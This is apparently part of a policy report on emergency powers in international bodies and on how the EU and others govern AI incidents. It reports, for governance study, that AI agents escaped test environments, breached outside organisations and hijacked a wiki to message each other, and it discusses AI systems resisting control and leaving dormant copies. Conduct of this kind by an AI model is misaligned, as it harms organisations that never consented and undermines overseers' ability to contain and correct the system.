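- The UN Secretariat administers the office, which therefore lacks full autonomy, and the UN's shortage of cash threatened the trips needed to interview applicants in person.
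- The process is slow. A man named Yassine Chekkouri waited 14 months from the start of his case in June 2023 until the committee removed him.

In 2024 the Council also improved the process by giving applicants the full report on their case, except for security-sensitive passages, instead of a summary. The office is temporary, and its current mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. It serves only people on the list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and people on the UN's other sanctions lists have weaker means of review. The rollback was therefore partial, since the Council kept its power to blacklist people and accepted this check on only one list.

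### White's view of the EU

In his book *Politics of Last Resort*, Jonathan White worries more about a habit of governing than about individual powers. He argues that nobody in particular rules the EU in an emergency. Prime ministers, central bankers and Commission officials produce crisis measures together, often in informal groups, and present them as unavoidable. Responsibility is so spread out that voters cannot tell whom to remove, and White thinks the main effect is to protect existing economic policy from democratic challenge.

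White also sees the EU as structurally prone to emergency rule. Temporary arrangements tend to become permanent, as the euro rescue fund did, and they give national leaders and EU officials more power relative to parliaments. Those leaders and officials can then handle the next crisis in the same way. The growing use of Article 122 since 2020 fits this view, though the 2022 energy measures fit it less well because they were temporary.

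The other contributors to the forum accept that crises shift power but disagree about what is wrong with that. Political scientist Jens Steffek objects that White and Kreuder-Sonnen use the word "emergency" so broadly that it describes a style of persuasion. Political scientist Astrid Séville warns that talk of exceptional times encourages the measures its critics fear. She points to Germany, where governments restricted freedoms during the pandemic under an existing law and courts sometimes overruled them.

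Mathias Koenig-Archibugi of the London School of Economics challenges White most directly. He argues that European governments in the debt crisis followed their own voters quite closely, and that democracy failed because each government answered only to its own country. When Greece's finance minister told Wolfgang Schäuble he had a mandate to reject austerity, Schäuble replied that it was "my mandate against yours". White and Kreuder-Sonnen answer that following opinion polls is not enough for democracy, which also requires open debate, room for opposition and transparent procedures. Whatever German voters wanted, Greek voters had little influence over the lenders who set their country's budget.

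Markus Patberg, a political theorist, considers three remedies. The EU could write rules for emergencies in advance, bring crisis institutions under democratic control afterwards, or dismantle the parts that lack support. He doubts that any of them would work well. Rules written in advance might not constrain governments, because judges tend to defer to them during a crisis. The second and third remedies would usually need a treaty change, which a single government can block under the same unanimity rule that encourages governments to improvise in a crisis.

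### What the public thought

German opinion on the euro rescues supports Koenig-Archibugi's account. In a survey a few months after the first Greek rescue in 2010, 46% of Germans thought it desirable to help another EU country in severe financial difficulty during a crisis, and 45% did not. By early 2012, after the second rescue, 61% opposed payments to overindebted EU countries and 28% supported them. The two polls asked different questions, so they are hard to compare exactly, but the drop in support is large. Heupel and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that a referendum on the rescues would probably have failed in Germany. Angela Merkel's government lent anyway, but on strict conditions that most voters could just about tolerate.

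Trust in the EU as a whole fell during the debt crisis and rose during the pandemic. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, interviews about 1,000 people per country in most member states and asks whether they tend to trust the EU.

| Survey | Tend to trust the EU |
|---|---|
| Spring 2007, before the financial crisis | 57% |
| Spring 2012, during the debt crisis | 31% |
| Autumn 2019, before the pandemic | 43% |
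| Winter 2020–21, during the pandemic | 49% |
| Spring 2025 | 52% |

Ministers bypassed the European Parliament in both crises, so procedure alone cannot explain why trust moved in opposite directions. People associated the EU with budget cuts in the first crisis and with vaccines and recovery money in the second. Trust in national governments also fell steeply after 2007, which suggests people were partly reacting to the economy. Pandemic figures are not fully comparable with earlier ones because some interviews moved online and the United Kingdom, where trust was low, had left the EU.

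Survey experiments can separate the effects of procedure and results better than polls can. In an experiment published in the European Journal of Political Research in 2017, Michael Bechtel, Jens Hainmueller and Yotam Margalit showed Germans rescue packages with different features. Fewer than a quarter of the public rejected rescues on principle, and the rest responded mainly to the cost and to how countries shared it. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world, published in 2019, and found that both how an international organisation made decisions and what it achieved affected people's confidence in it.

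Neither experiment tested whether people would accept an emergency decision that bypassed a parliament or a veto, but the second makes it doubtful that the public cares only about results.

### A test for emergency measures

Under traditional legal tests, an emergency measure must be necessary and proportionate to the danger. Berkeley law professors Chachko and Linos argue in *Emergency Powers for Good* (2024) that these tests make little sense for measures that deliberately change society. The EU's recovery fund, for example, also paid for renewable energy and moved money from richer to poorer countries, which was more than the pandemic strictly required. They would uphold such a measure if it meets four conditions, which they later applied to the €90 billion loan as well.

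1. There is a real and severe emergency.
2. A broad consensus supports the measure, including political opponents and minorities.
3. It does not discriminate, and it does not fall especially hard on vulnerable groups, including ones that discrimination law overlooks, such as isolated communities.
4. The procedure is transparent and the measure has a time limit.

The test applies only to stable democracies with strong courts. Donald Trump's border wall and Joe Biden's cancellation of student debt both fail because they lacked consensus. George W. Bush's rescue of American carmakers in 2008 passes because leaders of both parties supported it. The EU's recovery fund also passes, although the EU will be repaying the debt until 2058, and Mario Draghi proposed in 2024 to make key elements of the fund permanent.

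Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, accuse the professors of excusing illegal acts whose aims they like. Schmidt and Kimbrell's employer, the conservative Americans for Prosperity Foundation, called the test "a thinly veiled attempt" to enact progressive policy without democratic process, in *AFP Foundation Responds to Law Profs Advocating for Abusing Emergency Powers* (2024). Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, reply that the test is restrictive and favours neither party. The American examples support them on this point, since the test rejects a Democratic president's flagship policy and approves a Republican's.

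The charge of excusing illegality is harder to answer. Chachko and Linos themselves use the phrase "unlawful but justified" in their Just Security article. A judge who applied the test openly would have to uphold an unlawful measure because enough politicians had supported it.

"Broad consensus" is also hard to define. Most EU governments backed the freeze of Russia's central bank assets, but four of them attached a warning. Counting governments does not measure how much the dissenters stand to lose, which was Belgium's concern over the reparations loan.

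### Which decisions kept their acceptance

The table applies the four conditions and the signs of legitimacy used so far to thirteen cases. Chachko and Linos designed their test for measures that transform a society, so for the other cases it serves only as a checklist. The last column is a judgement based on votes, court rulings, compliance and what members did afterwards.

| Case | Signs of acceptance | Signs against | Conditions missed | Acceptance kept? |
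|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists, 2001 | States still apply them | EU courts annulled freezes | Transparency, protection of the vulnerable, time limit | No, partly regained through the Ombudsperson |
| SARS travel warnings, 2003 | Members wrote the power into law | Protests from affected governments | Prior consensus | Yes |
| Defence of Turkey, 2003 | France let another committee decide | Lasting damage to trust | None | Yes for the decision, less so for the alliance |
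| Swine flu alarm, 2009 | Review found no commercial influence | Inquiry criticised the secrecy | Transparency | No, and the WHO changed its practice |
| IMF exception, 2010 | Board approved it | Critical evaluation, repeal in 2016 | Transparency, time limit | No |
| Rescue conditions for Greece, 2010–2018 | Greek parliament approved the programmes | 61% voted against the proposed terms in 2015 | Protection of the vulnerable | More among lenders than in Greece |
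| ECB bond-buying promise, 2012 | EU court upheld it | Bundesbank dissent, German court's limits | Time limit | Largely |
| EU recovery fund, 2020 | All 27 countries ratified the borrowing | Hungary and Poland delayed it | None, according to Chachko and Linos | Yes |
| Protection for Ukrainians, 2022 | Unanimous vote, four extensions | Legal criticism of the extensions | Time limit, increasingly | Yes |
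| SAFE defence loans, 2025 | Nineteen countries applied | Parliament's lawsuit | Time limit | Yes for the loans, disputed for the procedure |
| Snapback on Iran, 2025 | All 15 Council members agreed to the rule in 2015 | Russia and China reject the result | Consensus when used | Only among some states |
| Freeze of Russian assets, 2025 | 25 of 27 governments in favour | Two lawsuits | Time limit | Undecided |
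| €90 billion loan, 2026 | Three countries agreed to stay out | Dispute over the next loan | None | Yes for the first loan |

The decisions that fared worst were the blacklists, the swine flu alarm and the IMF's exception, which were not transparent enough and all led to a rollback. Lacking an effective time limit seems to have done less harm, since the protection for Ukrainians and the ECB's promise both kept most of their support without one. These cases are suggestive at best, because they are few and well known, and because people probably look harder for procedural faults when they dislike a result.

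Prior consent helped, but it did not guarantee acceptance, as the disputes over the snapback and over the next loan to Ukraine show.

### Whether success is enough

SARS is the best case for judging a procedure by its results. If Gro Harlem Brundtland had waited for the members' permission to issue travel warnings, more people might have died. Many people affected by a crisis never had a say in the institution's rules, and they may reasonably care more about whether the institution protects them. Kreuder-Sonnen partly agrees. He thinks good results can make up for a loss of participation if the measure was a last resort and nothing less drastic would have worked.

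One difficulty is that officials must decide before anyone knows the result, as with the swine flu alarm of 2009. An official who expects people to judge only the outcome has a reason to hide doubts or delay. Success is also hard to define. Spanish borrowing costs fell after Draghi's promise to save the euro, but Greeks who lost wages or pensions under the rescue conditions could judge the same policy differently.

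Good results are also no guide to how an institution will use the same power next time. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2015), in *Which post-Westphalia?*, therefore judge international authority only by how it is set up and constrained. They rate how it is set up on a scale from democratic lawmaking to self-empowerment in the name of necessity, and note that authority of either kind can produce good or bad policies. The WHO's action against SARS would rank near the bottom of that scale, despite its good results.

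The EU judges took a similar approach in Kadi's case. They accepted that the freeze might be justified but annulled it because he had never had the chance to answer the case against him. Giving him the reasons after the freeze would not have delayed it or warned him in advance, so the need to act fast could not excuse the failure to do so.

The success of an emergency measure justifies that single act better than it justifies a permanent power. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that proportionality can justify only measures that remain exceptional, and that lasting authority needs some form of democratic approval. The WHO's powers meet much of that standard, because member states approved them after SARS. The Security Council never sought separate authorisation from the UN's members for its power to legislate, and it can still use that power whenever its five permanent members agree.

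## Emergency rules for AI incidents as they stand

In an emergency, the European Commission can keep an AI model off the EU market without first asking ministers for a decision. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that the European Parliament passed by 523 votes to 46 and the Council then adopted. The power is delegated in advance, like SACEUR's authority over air defence. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes serious harm or an immediate risk of it. Most other rules on such incidents only require companies to report what happened.

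### What developers must report, and how fast

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which run products such as chatbots, to report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights.

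A voluntary code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's involvement, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Developers that have not signed the code still have to report, but have no fixed deadline.

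The Future Society, a think tank, names California and New York as the other two jurisdictions that require AI incident reports. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Rule | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
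| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | State regulator |

Illinois has a similar law that takes effect on the same day as New York's. It will also require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

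Slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, warn against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The EU code deals with this through a short first report and a fuller one later.

The definitions may matter more than the deadlines. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An AI system that broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore never trigger the 15-day deadline.

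The NIST slides also warn that a duty to report is no substitute for the capacity to respond. The Future Society says no US federal plan sets out what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. California enforces its law with fines, but the law does not let officials order a developer to withdraw a model.

### From an alarm to an order in the EU

The AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission appointed 60 scientists to the panel in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

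1. A majority of the panel, at least 31 members, must support the alert. The panel's rules have to provide for voting by silence procedure, so the experts need not meet.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when it has the answer.
3. Before taking any measure, the AI Office informs the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative.
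4. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes. If the AI Office sees no need for any of this, it closes the alert.

Two weeks could be far too long in an emergency, but the Commission can act without an alert. The EU has therefore only partly separated alarm from response, a split that Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen proposed for the WHO.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. When it evaluates a model, it can demand the source code, the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and whatever access the developer's own employees have, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can then request that the developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it (European Commission's *Article 93*). A developer that refuses may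 be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 2026 regulation, which took effect on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026)), added an emergency procedure. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It may do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. In ordinary proceedings that may end in a fine, a developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

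The second part of the trigger could be a problem, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer has followed every rule. The Commission would then have to request a restriction under Article 93, which requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

Member states do not vote at any of these steps. A committee of their representatives approved the two procedural regulations, and the AI Board gives advice or receives notice. Governments therefore can neither veto action against a company they want to protect nor vote to make the Commission act. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

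Because there is no veto, a shortage of staff or expertise is more likely to cause delay. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the EU aimed to have more model-evaluation capacity in operation by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

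### What international bodies can do

No international official can declare an AI emergency the way the head of the WHO can declare a health emergency. The closest thing to a technical alarm service is a network of government AI institutes, which first met in November 2024. Its members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. They test models together and compare their methods. In an emergency they could exchange findings within hours, but nothing obliges them to, and the network cannot give orders to companies.

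The leaders of the G7 can confer at short notice and coordinate what each government does at home, as they have on sanctions against Russia. The group has had a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers since 2023. Participating developers publish reports on how they follow the code through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. These reports describe general practice and are too infrequent to serve as a warning.

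The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic breaches described below, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. The monitor helps researchers compare incidents, but it depends on others to make them public first.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 AI experts and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel summarises research and has no power to inspect companies. The dialogue is for discussion, and its first two meetings are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Only the Security Council could bind every state, and the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, can each veto its resolutions.

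### The EU's general crisis machinery

If an AI incident disrupted hospitals or payments in several European countries, the EU could also use its general crisis arrangements. The main one is the Integrated Political Crisis Response, which dates from 2013. The country chairing the Council decides whether to activate it, and any member state can ask it to. At the first level, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service write common situation reports. At full activation, the chair also brings together ambassadors, EU officials and outside experts to prepare decisions.

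For COVID-19, the EU began sharing information under its crisis response arrangements on 28 January 2020 and fully activated them on 2 March, almost five weeks later. It fully activated them within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The arrangements give governments the same facts and a place to settle differences, but they don't change the voting rules, so one government could still block sanctions on a foreign state that had used AI in an attack.

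In June 2025, the Council adopted a more specialised plan for cyber crises as a non-binding recommendation. Under the plan, national response teams share technical details of an attack. EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber crisis authorities, assesses its cross-border effects and advises politicians. If the crisis is serious enough, ministers take over through the general crisis arrangements.

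The cyber plan would suit an incident in which an AI system was attacking computer networks, but it would help little if a chatbot was producing illegal images or dangerous medical advice. The plan's other advantage is that victims also report incidents, because a separate EU law requires organisations in essential sectors to give an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours, sooner than any deadline in the AI code. The first official news of an AI incident could therefore come from an organisation under attack, which might not know that an AI system was responsible.

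### Agents outside their test environments

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. In 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
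- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. They had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.
- 30 July: Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to outside organisations (Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026)). It found them by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).
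- 2 August: The Commission's enforcement powers began.
- 5 September: OpenAI confirmed a separate incident from the spring, in which its agents had taken over a disused German wiki to exchange messages.
- 9 October: Virkkunen said the Commission had sent its first formal questions to developers of the most advanced models. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control the same day, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.
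- 4 December: Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Eighty days passed between OpenAI's first disclosure and Virkkunen's remarks on 9 October, and for the first twelve the Commission could not compel answers. No government delayed the Commission. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found them insufficient. The office's formal questions covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot leave.

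The Commission took longer to ask questions than ministers had needed to pass several binding emergency measures. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission was establishing responsibility for past events, not trying to stop an attack in progress. Its strongest power, keeping a model off the market, would not have stopped these agents, because it does not affect a model that a developer is running in its own tests. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff were best placed to end the evaluation.

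The German wiki incident also exposed a gap in the reporting rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered what the agents had been doing for two months. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. Nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. A deadline that starts when the developer notices an incident is also of little use if the developer does not notice it.

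### The research exemption

The planned investigations may fail because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this problem in October. Lawyers argue that the exemption covers the summer's incidents, since they happened during tests. OpenAI's account supports them on one point, that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model the company had never released. The duty to report serious incidents starts only once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web.

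People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be stronger if a released model had been involved. OpenAI said that several models were involved, and the phrase "chiefly responsible" does not rule out a role for other models.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one once the agents reached another organisation's systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation, and these developers meant to keep their agents inside one. On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better case.

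There are good reasons to protect research. Developers discover dangerous behaviour by testing for it, and if every failed test could lead to a fine, they might test less or keep quiet about the results. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and encouraged other developers to do the same. But the organisations the agents entered had not agreed to take part in research. A developer's most capable models are often unreleased, so a broad research exemption could leave the Commission with the least power over the models that most need watching. National laws against hacking and EU data protection law still apply to such cases, though neither was designed for emergency control of an AI model.

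### Grok and parallel national responses

In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented, including minors. Users only had to upload a photograph and ask. Governments responded separately, and Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes the reaction.

Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. French authorities widened an existing one and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network on which Grok operates. India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.

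xAI responded by blocking such images in places where they were illegal, which left users elsewhere able to make them. Just Security blames missing infrastructure, since governments wanted to act but had no channel for acting together, and it proposes a rapid response network of AI institutes. It considers this an easy case, because no country protects sexual images of children as free speech.

Its verdict that nobody effectively stopped Grok is a little harsh. Major governments acted within days without needing anyone else's consent, and xAI changed its product for their residents. Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their bans within weeks, after receiving assurances. Acting alone worked because xAI could switch a feature off country by country. An agent spreading between computer networks would spread across borders, so a government acting alone would protect its own residents much less.

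A common European rule took longer. During the scandal, 57 members of the European Parliament called for the AI Act to ban "nudification" tools. In July 2026 the EU added a ban to the Act, which began to apply on 2 December, about a year after the images first appeared.

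## Which procedures would work for a sudden AI incident

Governments take hours to days to coordinate, and an AI agent that copies itself between computer networks could do most of its damage before they had agreed to meet. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a single manipulated image compromised up to a million AI agents, each passing it on to others. The time this took grew with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number doubled every minute, for example, it would take about ten minutes to go from one agent to a thousand, and ten more to reach a million.

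The cause may also be unclear. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another, and the explanation is still disputed. Harm may come from interactions among many AI systems, so investigators may never trace it to a single source.

In an epidemic, doctors see the patients and public laboratories can identify the virus, but an AI system's records and the means to switch it off usually belong to a private company. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are often the only ones who can see a danger early and have the least incentive to report it. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, so other governments may have little legal power over a company whose system is harming their citizens.

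### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

Governments faced a similar lack of information after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a treaty on early notification. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so a month later. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

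The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), sets out these steps.

1. A state judges whether an accident under its jurisdiction has caused, or may cause, a release across a border that could matter for another state's radiological safety.
2. If so, it must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where.
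3. The IAEA passes the warning on to its members and other international organisations.
4. The state supplies details, such as the likely cause, the weather and its protective measures, and keeps them up to date.

Every party must also name a contact point that is available at all times. The treaty gives nobody the power to inspect a reactor or order it to close, which is probably one reason governments agreed so quickly.

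It also has weaknesses. It requires states to report accidents "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the state where an accident happens judges whether it is significant. Reporting other nuclear accidents is voluntary, and a state can opt out of binding dispute settlement. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals in Russia. Russian authorities denied that the large nuclear plant there was involved, and no country has accepted responsibility, according to *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*. ENSREG (2018), a group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that an international commission could not reach a joint conclusion.

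A similar treaty for AI would be easier to evade. Other countries can detect a nuclear accident that a government hides, because their monitors pick up the fallout. A failure inside one company's servers may leave no trace abroad until it does harm. An AI treaty would also need national laws that require companies to report such failures to their own governments within hours.

### Which incidents need an international response

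Such a treaty would also need a clearer trigger than "significance". Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible factors and settled on eight criteria, which they arranged in a flowchart. Assessors use it to decide whether to escalate an incident for an international response, issue an alert to share information or offer help, or discard the incident.

1. Was AI a cause? Assessors record how confident they are and keep uncertain cases under review.
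2. Is the system in scope? The flowchart excludes no field, not even the military.
3. Has one of three dangers appeared? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of them leads to immediate escalation, even before anyone has come to harm.
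4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Assessors combine incidents that share a root cause and occur close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of use and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. How severe is the harm? Assessors identify the type of harm and rate it on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) leads to escalation.
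6. Does it cross borders? Confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or if containing it requires action abroad. Other cross-border spread leads to an alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, assessors escalate.
8. Was it a near miss? Assessors issue an alert if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

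The third criterion matters most for a sudden incident. Under both California's law and the EU's, a developer's duty to report depends mostly on harm that the developer may be unable to see.

Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten past incidents. In their test, five led to escalation: a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, Grok's sexualised images, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two linked Russian disinformation operations. Two led to alerts: an exposed database that researchers found, with about 1.5 million access tokens on a platform for AI agents, and an agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The team discarded the other three: an alleged ricin plot in India with no confirmed AI role, the Israeli military's targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried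 out a school shooting in Canada.

The results suggest that much depends on who does the assessment. The team discarded the targeting systems because they were military, although the flowchart does not exclude military systems. The paper also gives two explanations for escalating the Grok case. In one passage, the reason is the combined severity of the harm, while in another, no type of harm reached level 4 and only the spread across borders counted. The team was applying its own criteria to past events, without a deadline. Officials who disagreed about these points during an incident could lose hours.

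Psychological harm from chatbots raises a different problem, because it crosses borders every day and so would always qualify for escalation. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating it only when it rises above an agreed baseline. They do not settle which institution should apply the criteria, the question that divided governments most over the UN's proposed Emergency Platform.

### Agreements and teams prepared in advance

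Governments also need a response they can adopt quickly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, recommends that governments draft agreements now and keep them ready. The paper argues that rivalry between the United States and China rules out most binding global rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

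Under their proposal, governments would settle the scope, main duties and wording of such a treaty beforehand. They would write it in separate parts, so they could use whichever suited the crisis, and have existing bodies ready to enforce it. Crossing an agreed "red line", such as using AI to design a biological weapon, could activate certain protocols. Their example is an American-led draft on refrigerant gases that was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty in 2016. It suggests that a finished text saves time once governments want to act, but it is weak evidence about a crisis that lasts hours.

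Their proposals for national law would help more on the first day. Each government would have emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and contact other countries, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency requirements. Governments would give their AI institutes formal crisis duties, and allied institutes would form joint rapid-response teams. Developers would build "kill switches" into their systems.

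Wilkinson and colleagues also compare three past crises. They argue that the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked because the harm affected all the major powers, suitable institutions existed, the facts were clear and authority was concentrated. COVID-19 lacked these conditions, and governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines. An AI failure that froze payments everywhere might resemble 2008. One that looked like an attack by one great power on another would probably divide governments as COVID-19 did, however good the draft treaty was.

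Just Security has a more specific plan for the AI institutes. Those of Britain, Canada, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States would form a standing network with a Chinese counterpart. Members would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of an AI harm crossing a border. Separate agreements would require each government to respond within its own legal powers and to meet a minimum that every signatory could manage. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with allies, which already share intelligence. That network would be easier to set up, but it would leave out China, one of the two countries that matter most. Either network might help with a slow-moving case like Grok, but 48 hours is too long to wait when an agent is still spreading.

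*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a study of British readiness, recommends that, as an easier first step, each government name a lead institution for every type of AI crisis and check in advance whether its contacts with developers and allied regulators work.

### Six mechanisms applied to AI

A prepared conditional statement suits the first hours because governments can issue it before anyone knows the cause. NATO's officials wrote an "if" into the Article 5 text of 2001 for this reason. An AI version could commit governments to preserve records, share technical warnings and avoid blaming a state until investigators report. Governments would have to agree on the wording beforehand and keep officials on call to approve its use. A single government's objection would block the statement, and issuing it would not stop a running AI system.

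An official given authority in advance could stop a sudden AI incident if the official had legal power over the company. The European Commission has such power over the EU market, but no international official does. The country hosting the servers would have to give the official's orders legal force, and members would have to list the permitted steps precisely. If the host country had to approve each order, the arrangement would work like the dual key in Bosnia, where one unwilling official could prevent action. The official might also ask governments before acting, as NATO's commander did in 2014.

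An expert-advised alarm needs specialists on call and more than one level of warning, so that an early alert does not automatically lead to shutdowns. The experts would also need the developer's data, because without it they could only confirm what victims already knew. Many of the best-qualified people work for developers or receive money from them, and the swine flu alarm showed how much damage undisclosed interests can do. Criminals might also learn from a public alarm about a weakness that nobody had yet fixed.

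Majority voting would come too late for the first day. The EU took six days to pass an urgent proposal for gas-saving rules in 2022. A vote is better suited to deciding whether to extend an emergency order or compensate those it harmed. Even then, the majority would depend on the country that hosted the AI company. EU leaders were unwilling to outvote Belgium on the loan backed by Russian assets, and outvoting the United States over a company in California would be harder.

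A smaller group can move faster if it includes the countries that host the developer and its data centres. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that cutting off computing power is easier where the computers are. The group would fail if the system had already spread to servers elsewhere, or if someone had published or stolen the model's weights.

Automatic effect is the only one of the six procedures that could work within seconds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends "circuit breakers" for accidental loss of control, modelled on the automatic halts that stock exchanges use. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, it recommends a planned series of stronger measures that people authorise one at a time. Officials would have to know which kind of incident they faced to choose between these responses, but the paper does not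 cover how to detect and verify an incident. An automatic halt also needs a measurable trigger, which attackers might set off deliberately to disable a service.

A time limit makes an automatic halt more acceptable, but the halt could end too early. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, since a hostile system could leave dormant copies behind. A safer rule would end the halt on a set date unless officials renewed it, but require a technical check before the system restarted.

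### An invented incident, hour by hour

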